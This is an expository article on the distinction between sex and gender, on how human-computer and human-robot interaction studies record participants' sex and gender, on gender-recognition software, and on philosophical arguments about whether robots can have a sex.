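# Sex and Gender in Human-Computer Interaction Research and the Design of Humanlike Machines

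## What sex and gender mean, and why machines raise the question

Sex and gender are two ways of classifying people. In everyday English, people mostly use the words interchangeably, but many academic disciplines distinguish them. Sex classifies bodies as male, female or intersex by reproductive role, anatomy, chromosomes and hormones; intersex people have bodily traits that do not all fit one sex. Gender is the set of social roles, norms, identities and expressions attached to being a man, a woman or another gender. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use and respond to computers, report the sex or gender of the people they study but do not always make clear which they mean. They also build and test machines with human features, such as voice assistants and robots with faces, and users often call these machines "he" or "she".

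### What the two words cover

*Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (National Academies, 2022) defines sex, for use in surveys and clinics, as a cluster of traits: external genitalia, gonads, chromosomes, hormones, and secondary characteristics such as breasts or facial hair. Medical staff in Western countries normally choose one of two sexes for a newborn's birth certificate by looking only at the genitals. The other traits usually match the recorded sex, but not always, and some change later in life.

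The panel describes gender as linking identity, expression and cultural expectations, which people easily confuse. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, something else or neither. Gender expression is how a person signals gender to others, for instance through hair, clothes and behaviour. A culture also attaches expectations about status, character and conduct to sex traits, and a gender role is a set of these expectations. Noba, a psychology textbook, describes gender roles as the behaviours, attitudes and personality traits that a given culture marks as masculine or feminine. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex on their original birth record, while a cisgender person's matches it. "Nonbinary" is an umbrella term for identities outside the categories of man and woman.

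In *The Metaphysics of Gender*, Elizabeth Barnes gives an example that requires most of this vocabulary. Ama's sex is female, her gender identity is neither man nor woman, and her gender expression is ambiguous enough that people often say they cannot tell which she is. She uses the women's bathroom because she faces the least harassment there and because she menstruates. A researcher who gives Ama a form with a single box for "gender" will not know which of these facts she had in mind when she answered.

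### Where the distinction came from

The distinction between sex and gender developed in opposition to biological determinism, the view that biology determines what men and women are like. In 1889 Patrick Geddes and J. Arthur Thomson argued that women conserve energy, which makes them passive and uninterested in politics, while men expend it, which draws them to public life. They concluded that women should not have the same political rights as men, because they believed no Act of Parliament could undo a difference that had evolved among the protozoa. *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender*, Mari Mikkola's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins its history of the debate with this case. The case shows why later feminists wanted a second word, since describing a social arrangement as a fact about sex already goes some way towards defending it.

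Simone de Beauvoir argued against the determinists in *The Second Sex* (1949) that a female child becomes a woman, and that discrimination marks women so deeply that its effects look natural. She was describing what is now called gender, but she didn't have a word for it. In *Distinguishing Between Sex and Gender*, Muehlenhard and Peterson (2011) searched PsycINFO, a database of psychological literature, and found 6,756 entries up to 1960 with "sex" in the title or abstract, but only 32 with "gender". Several of those 32 were false hits, and some of the rest concerned grammatical gender, as in the French *le* and *la*.

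The modern use of the word "gender" came from the clinic. John Money, Joan Hampson and John Hampson, at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, worked with people whose reproductive anatomy was ambiguous. From 1955 they distinguished between a patient's bodily make-up, the sex the patient was raised as, and what they called gender role. Gender role meant everything a person says or does to show the status of boy or man, girl or woman, including mannerisms, play, small talk and daydreams. They needed the term to state their finding that, in almost all of their patients, the sex of upbringing predicted gender role better than chromosomes, gonads, hormones or organs did.

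Money later relied too heavily on that finding. After a circumcision accident destroyed a baby boy's penis, a surgeon recommended reassignment, and Money's team told the parents to expect a female gender identity if they raised the child as a girl. Milton Diamond and colleagues traced the patient years later. After a troubled adolescence, he had returned to living as male and taken the name David Reimer. One case cannot settle how gender identity develops, but this one contradicts the idea that upbringing always decides it. Describing the case still requires the distinction between sex and gender, because the trouble was a mismatch between the role adults had chosen and the identity the child turned out to have.

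The psychoanalyst Robert Stoller clarified the terms in *Sex and Gender* (1968). He defined a person's sex as the "algebraic sum" of their bodily traits, which places most people under one of two bell curves, and gender as the amount of masculinity or femininity in a person. He divided gender into gender identity, the sense of belonging to a sex, and gender role, the behaviour a person shows to others. Project FEMSAG's *FEMSAG conceptual primers, 2nd round*, from the University of Bergen, describes how feminists took up these clinical terms. In *Sexual Politics* (1970), Kate Millett cited Stoller and John Money as authorities and added a point they had left out, that masculine and feminine roles differ in status and power. In *Sex, Gender and Society* (1972), Ann Oakley drew on anthropology to argue that societies draw the line between male and female in much the same place but disagree widely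 over what counts as masculine or feminine. Fortunati and Edwards (2022), in *Gender and Human-Machine Communication*, credit Oakley with proposing the distinction, but she took it from the clinicians.

In 1975 the anthropologist Gayle Rubin described a "sex/gender system", the arrangements by which a society turns the raw material of bodies into men and women. Her main example was the division of labour. Women can hunt and men can look after children, but a taboo on doing each other's work makes them economically dependent on each other, which sustains marriage. Rubin hoped for a society without gender, though not without sex. Linda Nicholson later called this way of thinking the coat-rack view, because it treats the sexed body as a rack on which each culture hangs its own ideas of masculinity and femininity.

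Psychologists took up the word "gender" after Rhoda Unger's 1979 article in *American Psychologist*. Unger noticed that researchers used "sex" for two different variables. One is the sex of the person under study, who may or may not differ from people of the other sex. The other is the sex that an observer perceives, which leads the observer to make assumptions about the person. Experiments had often failed to find differences between males and females where they readily found differences in what observers assumed about them. Unger proposed "gender" for the traits that people expect of males and females, whether or not males and females have those traits.

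By the 1980s some theorists saw gender as something people do rather than something they have. In *Doing Gender* (1987), the sociologists Candace West and Don Zimmerman described it as something people routinely accomplish in everyday interaction. They distinguished sex, sex category and gender. Sex depends on the criteria a society uses to classify bodies. Sex category is the everyday sorting of people as women or men by dress, voice and manner, which people do without checking anyone's chromosomes. Gender is behaving as others expect of someone in that category, and being held accountable for failing to.

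The philosopher Judith Butler went further, arguing in *Performative Acts and Gender Constitution* (1988) and *Gender Trouble* (1990) that gender is "performative", meaning that it is produced by repeated acts such as ways of walking, sitting and dressing. People usually assume these acts express a gender the person already has, but Butler argues that long repetition of the acts creates the impression of that inner gender. Other people keep the performance going by punishing those who get it wrong. On this view, a trans woman's gender is as real as anyone else's, because nobody's gender rests on anything more solid than repeated acts.

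### How three fields use the words

Medical researchers distinguish sex from gender mainly to separate biological causes from social ones. Ahmed, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Twenty years of sex and gender science in health research*, give the definitions adopted by their scientific society, the Organization for the Study of Sex Differences. Sex means biological attributes such as chromosomes, gene expression, hormones and anatomy, and gender means social roles, identities, expressions and institutions. A doctor assessing a patient's risk of heart disease might consider both, because menopause and polycystic ovary syndrome affect that risk biologically, while stress from running a household affects it through a social role. Under the editorial guidelines in *Sex and Gender Equity in Research*, authors should use "sex" for a biological classification, as far as they can confirm it, and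 should state whether they relied on self-report or an examination. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that sex and gender are "deeply entangled" in practice, and that researchers often cannot separate their effects in a living person.

Psychologists use the two terms less consistently. Muehlenhard and Peterson describe a doctoral student who asked people whether they were female or male, compared the two groups' scores on a questionnaire about hope, and reported a "sex difference". One examiner said she should write "gender difference" because she had not asked about chromosomes or genitals. Another said "sex difference" was correct because she had not measured masculinity or femininity. The style manual of the American Psychological Association recommends "gender" for women and men as social groups and "sex" where biology predominates, but textbook authors differ. Some call a gap in mathematics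 scores a sex difference and others a gender difference, while Janet Hyde used "sex" only for sexual behaviour and "gender" for everything else, including anatomy. Usage has still shifted towards "gender", which appeared in 61,816 PsycINFO entries between 2000 and 2011, compared with 38,311 for "sex".

In gender studies, "gender" refers more to an arrangement of power than to a trait of individuals. Sally Haslanger, for example, defines a woman as someone whom others systematically subordinate, and whom they single out for this treatment by bodily features, "observed or imagined", that they take as signs of a female role in reproduction. In this definition, the body matters through what other people believe about it. Many scholars in the field now write "sex/gender" as one term because they doubt that anyone can separate the two.

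### Four objections, and what can be said for the distinction

Gender norms may partly track real differences between the sexes. Conservatives and some evolutionary psychologists argue that certain generalisations about men and women are accurate and stem from the sexes' different roles in reproduction and infant care. Specific claims of this kind have often held up poorly. In 1992 *Time* magazine surveyed biological explanations in which a thicker corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves joining the brain's halves, might account for women's intuition and trouble with maps. The biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling replied that the structure varies greatly between individuals, that infants do not show the adult sex difference, and that practice improves map reading.

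But a defender of the distinction does not have to win every such case. The better reply, which Project FEMSAG develops, is that defining a trait is a separate task from explaining it. We can distinguish a person's anatomy from their temperament without knowing where the temperament came from. Norms also differ from averages. More women than men look after babies, whatever the cause, but it takes a norm to say that a man who does so has let himself down. Neuroscientists such as Anelis Kaiser object from the opposite side, arguing that experience shapes the brain so thoroughly that sex and gender become inseparable there. The same reply applies, because their findings concern causes. Their objection does weaken Oakley's stronger claim that children's gender roles have no biological origin at all, but the sex/gender distinction does not depend on that claim.

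A related dispute is about the word "woman". The philosopher Alex Byrne argued in 2020 that it means an adult human female, and so is not a gender word. Robin Dembroff replied that the word has several meanings and that Byrne had overlooked its uses in law and the media. Whoever is right, bodies and the expectations about them both still need names.

Critics also deny that everyone fits neatly into one of two sexes. Fausto-Sterling estimated that 1.7 per cent of people have some combination of traits outside the usual two patterns. Sports officials once barred the athlete Maria Patiño from women's events because a test had found XY chromosomes. She had female genitalia and had always lived as female, and she fought the decision and won. The dispute was over which trait should count, so a laboratory test could not have settled it. Alison Stone concludes that sex is a cluster concept, meaning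 that a person is female if they have enough of the features that tend to go together, with no single feature required. (Ben, another of Barnes's characters, is a trans man who has some female anatomy and has taken testosterone for several years, and he would fall somewhere in the middle.) Many biologists prefer to define sex by gametes, with males producing small sex cells and females large ones. On that definition there are two sexes, however much the other traits vary. The distinction between sex and gender is compatible with either view, because sex is still a classification of bodies even if its boundary is blurred. The National Academies panel also noted that most intersex people identify as male or female.

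Butler objects more fundamentally that if scientists and doctors decide what counts as sex, and already have ideas about men and women when they do so, then sex is a social product too, and perhaps was "always already gender". Thomas Laqueur's historical work supports this. He argues that until the late eighteenth century scholars thought of male and female as one sex, with the woman's organs as the man's turned inward, and used the same word for ovaries and testes, though other historians disagree. On Butler's account, a doctor who announces "it's a girl" is not only reporting a fact but also starting a lifetime of treatment that makes the child a girl. Butler accepts that bodies exist but denies that anyone ever encounters one free of social meaning.

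Stone answers that two things can both be social products without being the same thing. "Females are physically weaker" is a claim about sex that also implies women should leave the heavy lifting to others, but a claim that implies a norm is not itself the norm. The philosopher Ásta concedes even more to Butler but still keeps sex and gender as separate concepts. For Ásta, sex is a legal status that authorities confer on medical advice, at birth or after treatment, while gender is a status that people confer on each other in other ways. These arguments seem enough to keep the distinction usable, though they do not restore the older picture in which sex is plain fact and only gender is open to argument.

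The last objection is that there is no single way of being sexed or gendered, so any definition will describe only some people while claiming to describe everyone. Elizabeth Spelman argued in 1988 that females become particular kinds of women, and that race and class determine which kind. Betty Friedan had urged women to escape domesticity by finding jobs, when many poor and non-white women already had jobs. Catharine MacKinnon had defined women by sexual objectification, which meant different things for enslaved black women and for white women whom the same society considered pure. Mikkola replies that these examples refute particular definitions but leave open whether a better one exists. Iris Young proposed a looser definition, in which women form a series, like people waiting for the same bus, who need not share any trait or aim as long as they face the same objects and rules in their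 lives. Stone suspects that this definition still implicitly relies on a common feature. For empirical research, it is probably more sensible to take the modest approach of choosing and naming the trait, identity or norm that matters to the study.

### Machines without a body to classify

People also assign gender to nonhuman characters. Some publishers of picture books deliberately left the characters, often animals, without a gender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Claire Renzetti and Daniel Curran's observation that parents reading these books aloud made the great majority of the characters masculine, and made the helpful and caring ones feminine.

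Humanlike machines invite the same treatment, and more of it, because unlike an animal in a picture book, they answer when someone talks to them. The term covers robots, voice assistants, avatars and chatbots that have some human features of body, voice, language or manner. In *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994), Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University claimed that people apply to computers the social habits they have learned with other people, even while knowing that they face a machine. In one of their experiments, on politeness, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when that same computer asked for them than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings, although they were experienced users who did not believe it had any.

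The claim concerns users' behaviour rather than their beliefs. Nass and colleagues argued that a few cues, such as words, a voice or a familiar role, are enough to trigger a habit before the user stops to ask whether it fits. They rejected the explanations that users are ignorant or confused, or that they are really addressing the programmer. One of the habits they tested was responding to gender, for which they used male and female computer voices.

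Unger's two variables help show why machines are an odd case. Researchers can study both a person and an observer's assumptions about that person, and check one against the other. A voice assistant gives the observer plenty to react to, but it has no chromosomes, gonads or hormones and plays no part in reproduction. On the coat-rack view, it has no sexed body for gender to hang on. Some philosophers argue that a robot might still have a sex, though not one based on reproductive biology. Users who say "he" or "she" have generally not considered whether the machine has a sex. Either they are mistaken about its body, or the pronoun never depended on the body as much as the textbook definition of sex would suggest.

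## How researchers record the sex and gender of the people they study

Study participants have a sex, and nearly all have a gender as well, so researchers can ask about both. Many instead ask a single question and report the result in a line such as "20 participants (10 women)", so readers can't tell whether the other ten were all men.

### One question for two constructs

In research, a construct is an abstract property that a study defines and measures through indicators. Sex and gender are different constructs, but many forms have only one box for both, as in Ama's case. Most participants would give the same answer for each, so the flaw is hard to notice. But a trans man who ticks "male" has reported his gender, and a researcher who reads the answer as a description of his body will get some of it wrong. An intersex woman who has to choose between "female" and "intersex" can't record that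 she is both. The researcher can't tell from the spreadsheet which answers have these problems.

The construct a study needs depends on what it is trying to explain. If a team wants to know whether a headset or a sensor glove will fit its users, it needs information about their heads and hands. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of human-robot interaction (HRI) research by Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, lists height, hand and finger size and even hairstyle among the features that can matter. It mentions a Black police officer, portrayed in a film, whose standard helmet did not accommodate an afro. Gender identity does not help the team predict fit. Sex helps a little, since male hands are larger on average, but the ranges overlap so much that the team would do better to measure participants directly.

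Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that people who went through testosterone puberty tend to have longer and thicker vocal cords, and therefore lower voices. This group includes most cisgender men, many trans men, some trans women and many nonbinary people. An engineer who wants a speech recogniser to work for people with low voices needs to recruit from all of these people, and neither "men" nor "people recorded as male at birth" describes this group exactly.

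Now suppose the team is studying how people react to an assistant that plays the cheerful female secretary. Reactions might depend on whether participants live as women and have had people expect the same cheerfulness of them, rather than on hand size. The team should therefore ask about gender identity, and perhaps about experiences of sexism too. A trans woman belongs among the women in this study, but the team would count her among the men if they asked only about the sex on her birth certificate. If she then reacted as the other women did, her answers would make the difference between women and men harder to detect.

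Studies that depend on participants' bodies seldom describe those bodies. Seaborn and colleagues found information about bodies in only 102 of 827 studies, and in 59 of those it was implied by the task rather than stated. In one experiment, an impolite robot urged people to do squats, but the paper listed no physical requirements for taking part.

### What reviewers found in the published papers

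Those 827 studies come from 749 papers at the main HRI conference between 2006 and 2022. Seaborn and colleagues report that 787 of the studies, or 95.2 per cent, gave the participants' "sex and/or gender". The phrase is accurate because it is often unclear from the papers which of the two the researchers recorded.

That percentage is probably too high, though. The review's summary table counts 503 studies, about 61 per cent, that gave a number for men, women, trans people or others, and the review's later percentages use 503 as their base. The 787 studies had 55,032 participants in total, but the men, women, trans people and non-reporters in the review's tally add up to only 30,167. In *What and How Are We Reporting in HRI?*, Cordero, Groechel and Matarić (2022) read 236 studies from the same conference for 2019 to 2021 and found no gender data in 62 of them, about 26 per cent. Most HRI studies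 evidently record something about sex/gender, but a large minority do not record enough to count participants by sex/gender.

Some studies give incomplete numbers. Seaborn and colleagues found 74 that counted only one group, which was women in 61 of them. Other researchers used gender in place of something they could have asked about directly. One team recruited at a women's college because "typically women are in charge of cleaning their houses". Asking who does the cleaning would have found suitable participants of any gender. Another team assigned participants a sex/gender by watching them on video.

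Lagerstedt, Winkle and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Participant Gender in 15 Years of HRI User Studies*, examined all 684 full papers from the same conference between 2006 and 2021. They measured the balance between women and men with a simple score:

(women − men) ÷ (women + men)

A score of 0 means equal numbers, −1 means only men and 1 means only women. The average was −0.085, or roughly 20 per cent more men than women. Seaborn and colleagues counted 15,523 men and 14,310 women, a smaller gap, and found no significant difference. The two reviews cover somewhat different papers, and averaging scores gives a study of ten people the same weight as a study of a thousand. Where a paper said "20 participants (10 women)", Lagerstedt and colleagues had to assume the other ten were men, so their estimate from 684 papers partly relies on the habit they criticise of treating gender as two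 categories. In the full version of their review, *15 Years of (Who)man Robot Interaction*, they again found too many men and inconsistent or incomplete reporting.

HCI has a similar record. Offenwanger and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing bias in the gender representation of HCI research participants*, studied 1,147 papers from CHI, the field's leading conference, and found women persistently under-represented and nonbinary people almost invisible. In the HRI papers, nonbinary people made up 0.18 per cent of participants in 2020 and 0.46 per cent in 2021. Seventeen HRI papers from those two years included nonbinary participants. Six of them used a term such as "non-binary", and the rest used "other". Lagerstedt and colleagues counted everyone under "other" as nonbinary, but some of those people may have declined to answer, so the percentages could be too high.

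Speech researchers have more reason than most to define sex and gender, because a voice depends on both anatomy and habit. Sanchez and colleagues reviewed 107 papers published between 2013 and 2023 at Interspeech, a speech-technology conference. They chose papers that used sex or gender in the analysis and left out those that mentioned it only to describe or match the data. Even in this group, 79 papers (73.8 per cent) did not define gender, and 86 (80.4 per cent) did not separate it from sex. One paper claimed that vocal tract length "depends on the speaker's gender", but this is an anatomical trait, so the correct word is "sex". Another described its speakers as "34 male, 35 female, 17 transgender", which wrongly implies that a trans woman cannot also be a woman. Definitions became somewhat more common towards the end of the period, but most papers in 2023 still lacked them.

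Some of these researchers had little choice, because the public datasets they used had only two labels. Common Voice, a large collection of donated recordings, offered "female" and "male" in its 2021 release. By 2024 the options were "female/feminine", "male/masculine", "transgender", "non-binary" and "don't wish to say". The longer list leaves fewer people out, but it still combines separate questions. If a trans woman may tick only one box, she has to choose between "female/feminine" and "transgender", even though both describe her.

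### One experiment with two records

In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had American adults chat with AI systems and rate how masculine or feminine each one seemed. They recruited through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants, which had its own record of each person's sex. The researchers could compare that record with each person's answer to a question at the end of the experiment, "Which of the following best describes your gender identity?" The options were male, female, non-binary, genderqueer, two-spirit (an identity in some Indigenous North American cultures), genderfluid, agender, intersex and "prefer not to say". Male, female and intersex are words for sex, so the question mixed sex and gender.

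Of the 1,060 participants, 12 did not appear in Prolific's data and one had withdrawn consent to share it, which left 1,047 to compare. The survey and Prolific's records matched for 1,013 people and differed for 34, or 3.25 per cent. Among those 34, 24 had chosen something other than male or female in the survey, but Prolific listed them as one or the other. The remaining ten were male in one record and female in the other.

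Among the 34 mismatches, there is no reason to treat most of the 24 as errors. In the full sample, 19 people described themselves as non-binary, genderfluid or agender, and six preferred not to say. At least 18 of the 24 must therefore have named an identity, and at least five must have declined to answer. According to Sanchez and colleagues, Prolific asks for the sex on a person's official documents and lets them add their gender identity and trans history separately. A non-binary person with "female" on their passport can answer both questions truthfully and still be recorded as a mismatch.

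The ten who switched between male and female are harder to interpret. Some may be trans people whose documents still show the old category. Others may have clicked the wrong option, or someone else in the household may have used the account. The two records don't show which explanation is correct. The 1,013 matches also don't prove that sex and gender coincided in everyone else, because a trans man with updated documents would match too.

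How much this matters depends on how the data are used. Thirty-four people would hardly change an average taken over a thousand. But if the researchers had imported the platform's records instead of asking participants, they would have reported a sample made up entirely of men and women. They kept the self-reports, left the smaller groups out of the statistical comparison between 585 female and 450 male participants, and quoted some of those groups' written comments instead. One result in that comparison only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047). When a result is that close, classifying ten people differently could conceivably change whether a paper reports a difference.

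### Software that guesses

Automatic gender recognition software assigns people a gender from a photograph or recording, without anyone having to ask them. Companies use it in advertising, security and other areas, and researchers could use it to fill in gender data they forgot to collect. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) describes the usual procedure for faces. The software finds and crops the face in an image, then corrects for size, alignment, brightness and contrast. Next it extracts features, often the spatial arrangement of key points on the face, or else patterns of light and texture across the whole face. A classifier trained on labelled faces then chooses the label that fits best, which is nearly always "male" or "female".

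This procedure merges sex, gender expression and gender identity. The shape of a jaw is a bodily trait that correlates with sex. Hair and make-up belong to gender expression, and they seem to affect the result even in systems meant to analyse only the face. The classifier outputs a word for sex, which the customer then reads as the person's gender. Developers typically do not document whether they mean sex or gender. The image does not show a person's gender identity, so the software can get it right only when it happens to match the visible features.

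Voices raise the same problem, because anatomy and habit both shape a voice and a classifier receives only their combined effect. Twelve of the 107 papers that Sanchez and colleagues reviewed were about recognising gender from speech. They note that some datasets use labels given by the speakers, while others use labels from human annotators or another gender-recognition program. If the labels come from annotators, a program with 98 per cent accuracy is predicting perceived gender, because its score measures only how often it agrees with the annotators. Such a program could be useful to someone who wants to know how listeners will perceive a voice, provided that they report the result as perceived gender.

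The errors are more common for some groups than for others. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial services misclassified the gender of up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. In 2019 Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on photographs grouped by hashtag. On average the services gave the expected answer for 98.3 per cent of women and 97.6 per cent of men, but for only 87.3 per cent of trans women and 70.5 per cent of trans men. These figures are old, and current systems may do better on all four groups. But even a more accurate system will misclassify nonbinary people as long as its only possible answers are male and female.

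Quaresmini and Zanotti propose that people should be able to correct the gender label a system gives them, as they can when another person gets it wrong. This would be fairer than a label nobody can challenge, but if users can tell the system their gender, there seems to be little reason for it to guess first. Developers could also train a system to detect the sex recorded at birth more reliably, but Sanchez and colleagues warn that in the worst case such a system would be a tool for exposing trans people.

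### What the guidelines ask for

In *HCI Guidelines for Gender Equity and Inclusivity*, Scheuerman, Spiel and colleagues advise researchers to let participants describe their gender in their own words and name more than one if they wish. Published percentages may then add up to more than 100. They also advise against the label "other", which implies that some people are outside the norm. Cordero and colleagues adopt most of this advice for HRI and add that the question should be optional, because people who are unsure of their gender may find a compulsory question distressing. For large samples, where reading every answer is burdensome, they mention a list of five options: woman, man, non-binary, prefer not to disclose and prefer to specify. In *Eleven Years of Gender Data Visualization* (2023), Cabric, Bjarnadóttir and colleagues report that a list with space for a written answer is the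 most common approach among researchers who offer more than two options, but that national surveys and large databases have changed less.

The HCI guidelines also recommend "woman" and "man" over "female" and "male", except in medical studies. They acknowledge that some researchers want to reserve "female" and "male" for sex, while others think that insisting on the difference excludes trans people, because it invites the reply that a trans woman is a woman but not female. The recommendation works well for the study of the cheerful assistant but doesn't help with the headset study, because a question about identity, however carefully worded, yields no measurements. Spiel, Haimson and Lottridge, in *How to Do Better with Gender on Surveys*, reject the use of a single question for every study in this field, which seems right.

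Medical researchers have their own guidelines, *Sex and Gender Equity in Research* (SAGER), which a panel of 13 experts from nine countries developed. The guidelines cover the whole paper, from title and abstract to discussion. If the organisms studied differ by sex, researchers should design the study so that it can reveal sex differences, even unexpected ones. If people in the study also differ by gender, researchers should examine that too. According to *The importance of integrating gender differences in nursing research*, the World Health Organization has adopted the guidelines and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors endorses following them. Psychology journals were slower to adopt such rules. Cavanaugh and Abu Hussein (2020), in *Do journals instruct authors to address sex and gender in psychological science?*, checked the 89 journals of the American Psychological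 Association and found that eight had instructions on addressing sex and gender, none of which covered the results or discussion.

Researchers can follow SAGER in as little as a paragraph. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked AI language models to imagine who might have written various childish sentences. They state that "gender" in their paper means the social category a model assigns to the imagined writer, and that they make no claims about sex. They write "girl" and "boy" because the imagined writers are children, and avoid "female" and "male" throughout. Cabric and colleagues instead used "gender" for both sex assigned at birth and self-described gender, because the charts they were reviewing showed both. Both teams state their definition, so readers know what the word covers.

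HRI researchers disagree more with SAGER about analysis. Lagerstedt and colleagues do not want every study to test for gender differences by default. Of the papers they reviewed, 101 analysed participant gender, mostly as a possible source of distortion, and the results were mixed. If researchers split a small sample into women and men after the fact, they will sometimes find a difference by chance, and they can usually find a stereotype to explain it. But a team that never tests for differences may not notice that its robot works badly for women. A reasonable compromise is to publish participant counts by gender in every study, so that others can pool them, and to test for differences only with a reason stated in advance.

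Publishing the counts can make participants who gave rare answers identifiable. The HCI guidelines describe a transgender participant who could be in danger because a paper included so many personal details that readers could identify them. The risk depends heavily on sample size. Fadaei and colleagues had one agender participant among 1,060 people from across the United States, and anyone is unlikely to find that person from the published total. If a laboratory study lists one agender participant among 20 students in a single robotics department, along with age and year of study, any classmate could identify that person.

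Lagerstedt and colleagues ask authors to report how many people chose each option, even when the number is zero, because a zero shows that the option existed and nobody chose it. This is good advice, but in a small study it can produce a count of one, which could help readers identify the participant. Authors can still list every option they offered, combine the smallest groups in the published table, and keep gender separate from ages and quotations. One HRI paper that Seaborn and colleagues praise for its discretion reported only that a participant "self-reported as diverse gender".

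Researchers can also collect less data. The headset team can measure heads without asking participants what sex was recorded on their birth certificates. A team studying reactions to the assistant needs to ask about gender, but it has no obvious use for a participant's trans history unless its hypothesis concerns how people treated that participant earlier in life.

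## Can a machine have a sex, or only a gender?

The common view is that a machine can have a gender but not a sex. Roger Andre Søraa, who studies robots and society at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the usual reason in kjonnsforskning.no's *Intelligent robots may strengthen gender norms*. He says an engineer could install copies of human sexual organs in a robot, but they would be "mechanical, not biological". People would still give the robot a social gender, for instance by seeing broad shoulders or a beard as masculine.

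Sparrow, Horn and Eyssel (2023) argue in *Do Robots Have Sex?* that this view is too quick to dismiss the idea that robots can have a sex. They claim only that some robots would be male or female on at least one plausible account of sex, and philosophers have not agreed on which account is right. They discuss sex as reproductive biology, as a body that others would recognise as sexed, as social recognition, and as self-identification.

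### Sex as reproductive biology

On the biological account, an organism is male or female because it resembles a type, and the types differ in their role in reproduction. Robots have no such role. Sparrow and colleagues reply that babies and infertile men and women have a sex, so an individual can be male or female without being able to reproduce. If they are right, a robot's inability to reproduce doesn't rule out its having a sex.

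The point about infertility is true, but it does little to show that a robot could have a sex. An infertile woman's body is still organised in the way that produces eggs in other members of her species. A baby boy has testes that will normally make sperm later. We can say what is missing or undeveloped in each case because we already know which type the body resembles. A robot isn't infertile in this sense, because its body isn't of a type that produces eggs or sperm. A robot also has no sex if we treat sex as a cluster of traits, as Stone does, because it has at most the outward shape.

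Sparrow and colleagues add in a footnote that researchers in evolutionary robotics take seriously the idea that robots might reproduce. But reproduction isn't enough for sex either. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, and none are male or female. On the biological account, robots would have sexes only if there were two kinds of parent that made different contributions to their offspring, as males do with sperm and females with eggs.

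Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", is set in a factory that makes artificial people from a protoplasmic batter, in male and female models. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson discusses the play in *An Oscar for Wakamaru* (2016). The factory's director explains that customers want female robots as waitresses, shop-girls and secretaries, a reason based on gender rather than reproduction. Later the formula for the batter is lost, and the last surviving human sends a robot couple off to repopulate the world. If they succeed, they have a sex even on the biological account, but by then they are much more like animals than like a voice assistant.

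### Sex as a body that others would recognise

Sex could be defined by the body without reference to reproduction. Sparrow and colleagues suggest that having a sex might mean having a body that others would recognise as sexed if they became aware of it. A robot with genitals would then have a sex, and perhaps so would one with other bodily features that people associate with being male or female.

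They point out in support that people already talk about robots' "eyes" and "hands", which seem just as biological as sex. This is a good reply to Søraa, whose objection was about what the organs are made of, because if a camera can be an eye, metal and silicone don't seem to be the problem.

But "eye" and "hand" are largely functional words. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately, and we call both eyes because of what they do. Wakamaru, a yellow household robot from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, has two oval eyes on its face, but according to Robertson its camera is on top of its head. Only the camera is an eye in the functional sense, since the ovals just look like eyes, as a doll's do.

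Whether a robot can have genitals is less clear. Ovaries and testes produce eggs and sperm, and a robot's replicas would produce neither. But external genitals have other functions, including intercourse, and a sex robot's organs might serve that one. If so, the robot could have a penis or a vagina in roughly the way that it has hands. It still wouldn't follow that the robot was male or female, because those terms classify a whole body rather than a part. A human's genitals are usually good evidence about the rest of the body, but a robot's would not be evidence of anything further.

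The other argument concerns surgery. Many people accept that a surgically constructed vagina or penis, or the regular use of a genital prosthesis, can establish that someone is female or male. Sparrow and colleagues infer that a robot's genitals could do the same. This works only if the organ is sufficient by itself, but a detached prosthesis isn't male. If it matters that the organ belongs to a person with an identity, a hormonal history or a legal status, the argument doesn't carry over to a robot. People who define sex by gametes deny that surgery changes it, and people who define it by identity think surgery is unnecessary, so neither group has to accept the inference.

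Statues also pose a problem. Michelangelo's David has genitals that clearly indicate a sex, but most of us would call it a statue of a man and not a male. Sparrow and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a robot can share more properties with a person than a picture can. We can touch or cut a robot's red hair, so we might say that it "has red hair", while a photograph only shows someone who does. They concede that some of this is true of sculptures as well. But looking and feeling right is most of what matters for hair, and the two sides disagree about whether the same is true of sex.

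The account depends most heavily on the word "recognise". We normally recognise what is already there, so the body would have a sex before anyone looked at it, and we would still need to know what that sex consisted in. Sparrow and colleagues instead say that people's response to the robot's anatomy would ground its sex. But people's responses can change as they learn more, and someone who finds motors and a battery inside the body might decide that it only looks male.

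### Sex as social recognition

The case that robots can have a sex is strongest if bodies don't determine sex even in humans. Some theorists, following Judith Butler, treat sex as a form of gender. Sparrow and colleagues cite Sally Haslanger for the view that to have a sex is just to be treated as male or female. If that is right, and people divide robots into male and female and treat the two groups differently, then those robots have a sex in the same way that humans do. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over whether being treated as male or female gives something a sex or only a gender, and whether people really treat robots this way.

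Marcus Arvan, one of the philosophers they cite, supports less than they need on the question of what recognition gives a machine. His *Trans Women, Cis Women, Alien Women, and Robot Women Are Women* (2023) replies to Alex Byrne's claim that a woman is an adult human female. Arvan argues that "female" has two ordinary meanings, one about reproductive biology and the other about satisfying social norms. Eve, a robot in the film *WALL-E*, is a mostly featureless white oval, but viewers call her female because of her name and the way she talks and behaves. Viewers also call VIKI, the AI in the film *I, Robot*, female, though she has no body at all. Arvan concludes that robot women are women, because a woman is an adult who is "gendered female". But he also says that these robots are not biologically female, and expects any competent English speaker to agree. His argument therefore gives them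 only a gender, which the common view already allowed.

His examples are also fictional. Viewers who call Eve "she" are following a story in which Eve has feelings, so their choice of pronoun doesn't show what they would call a machine in their own kitchen.

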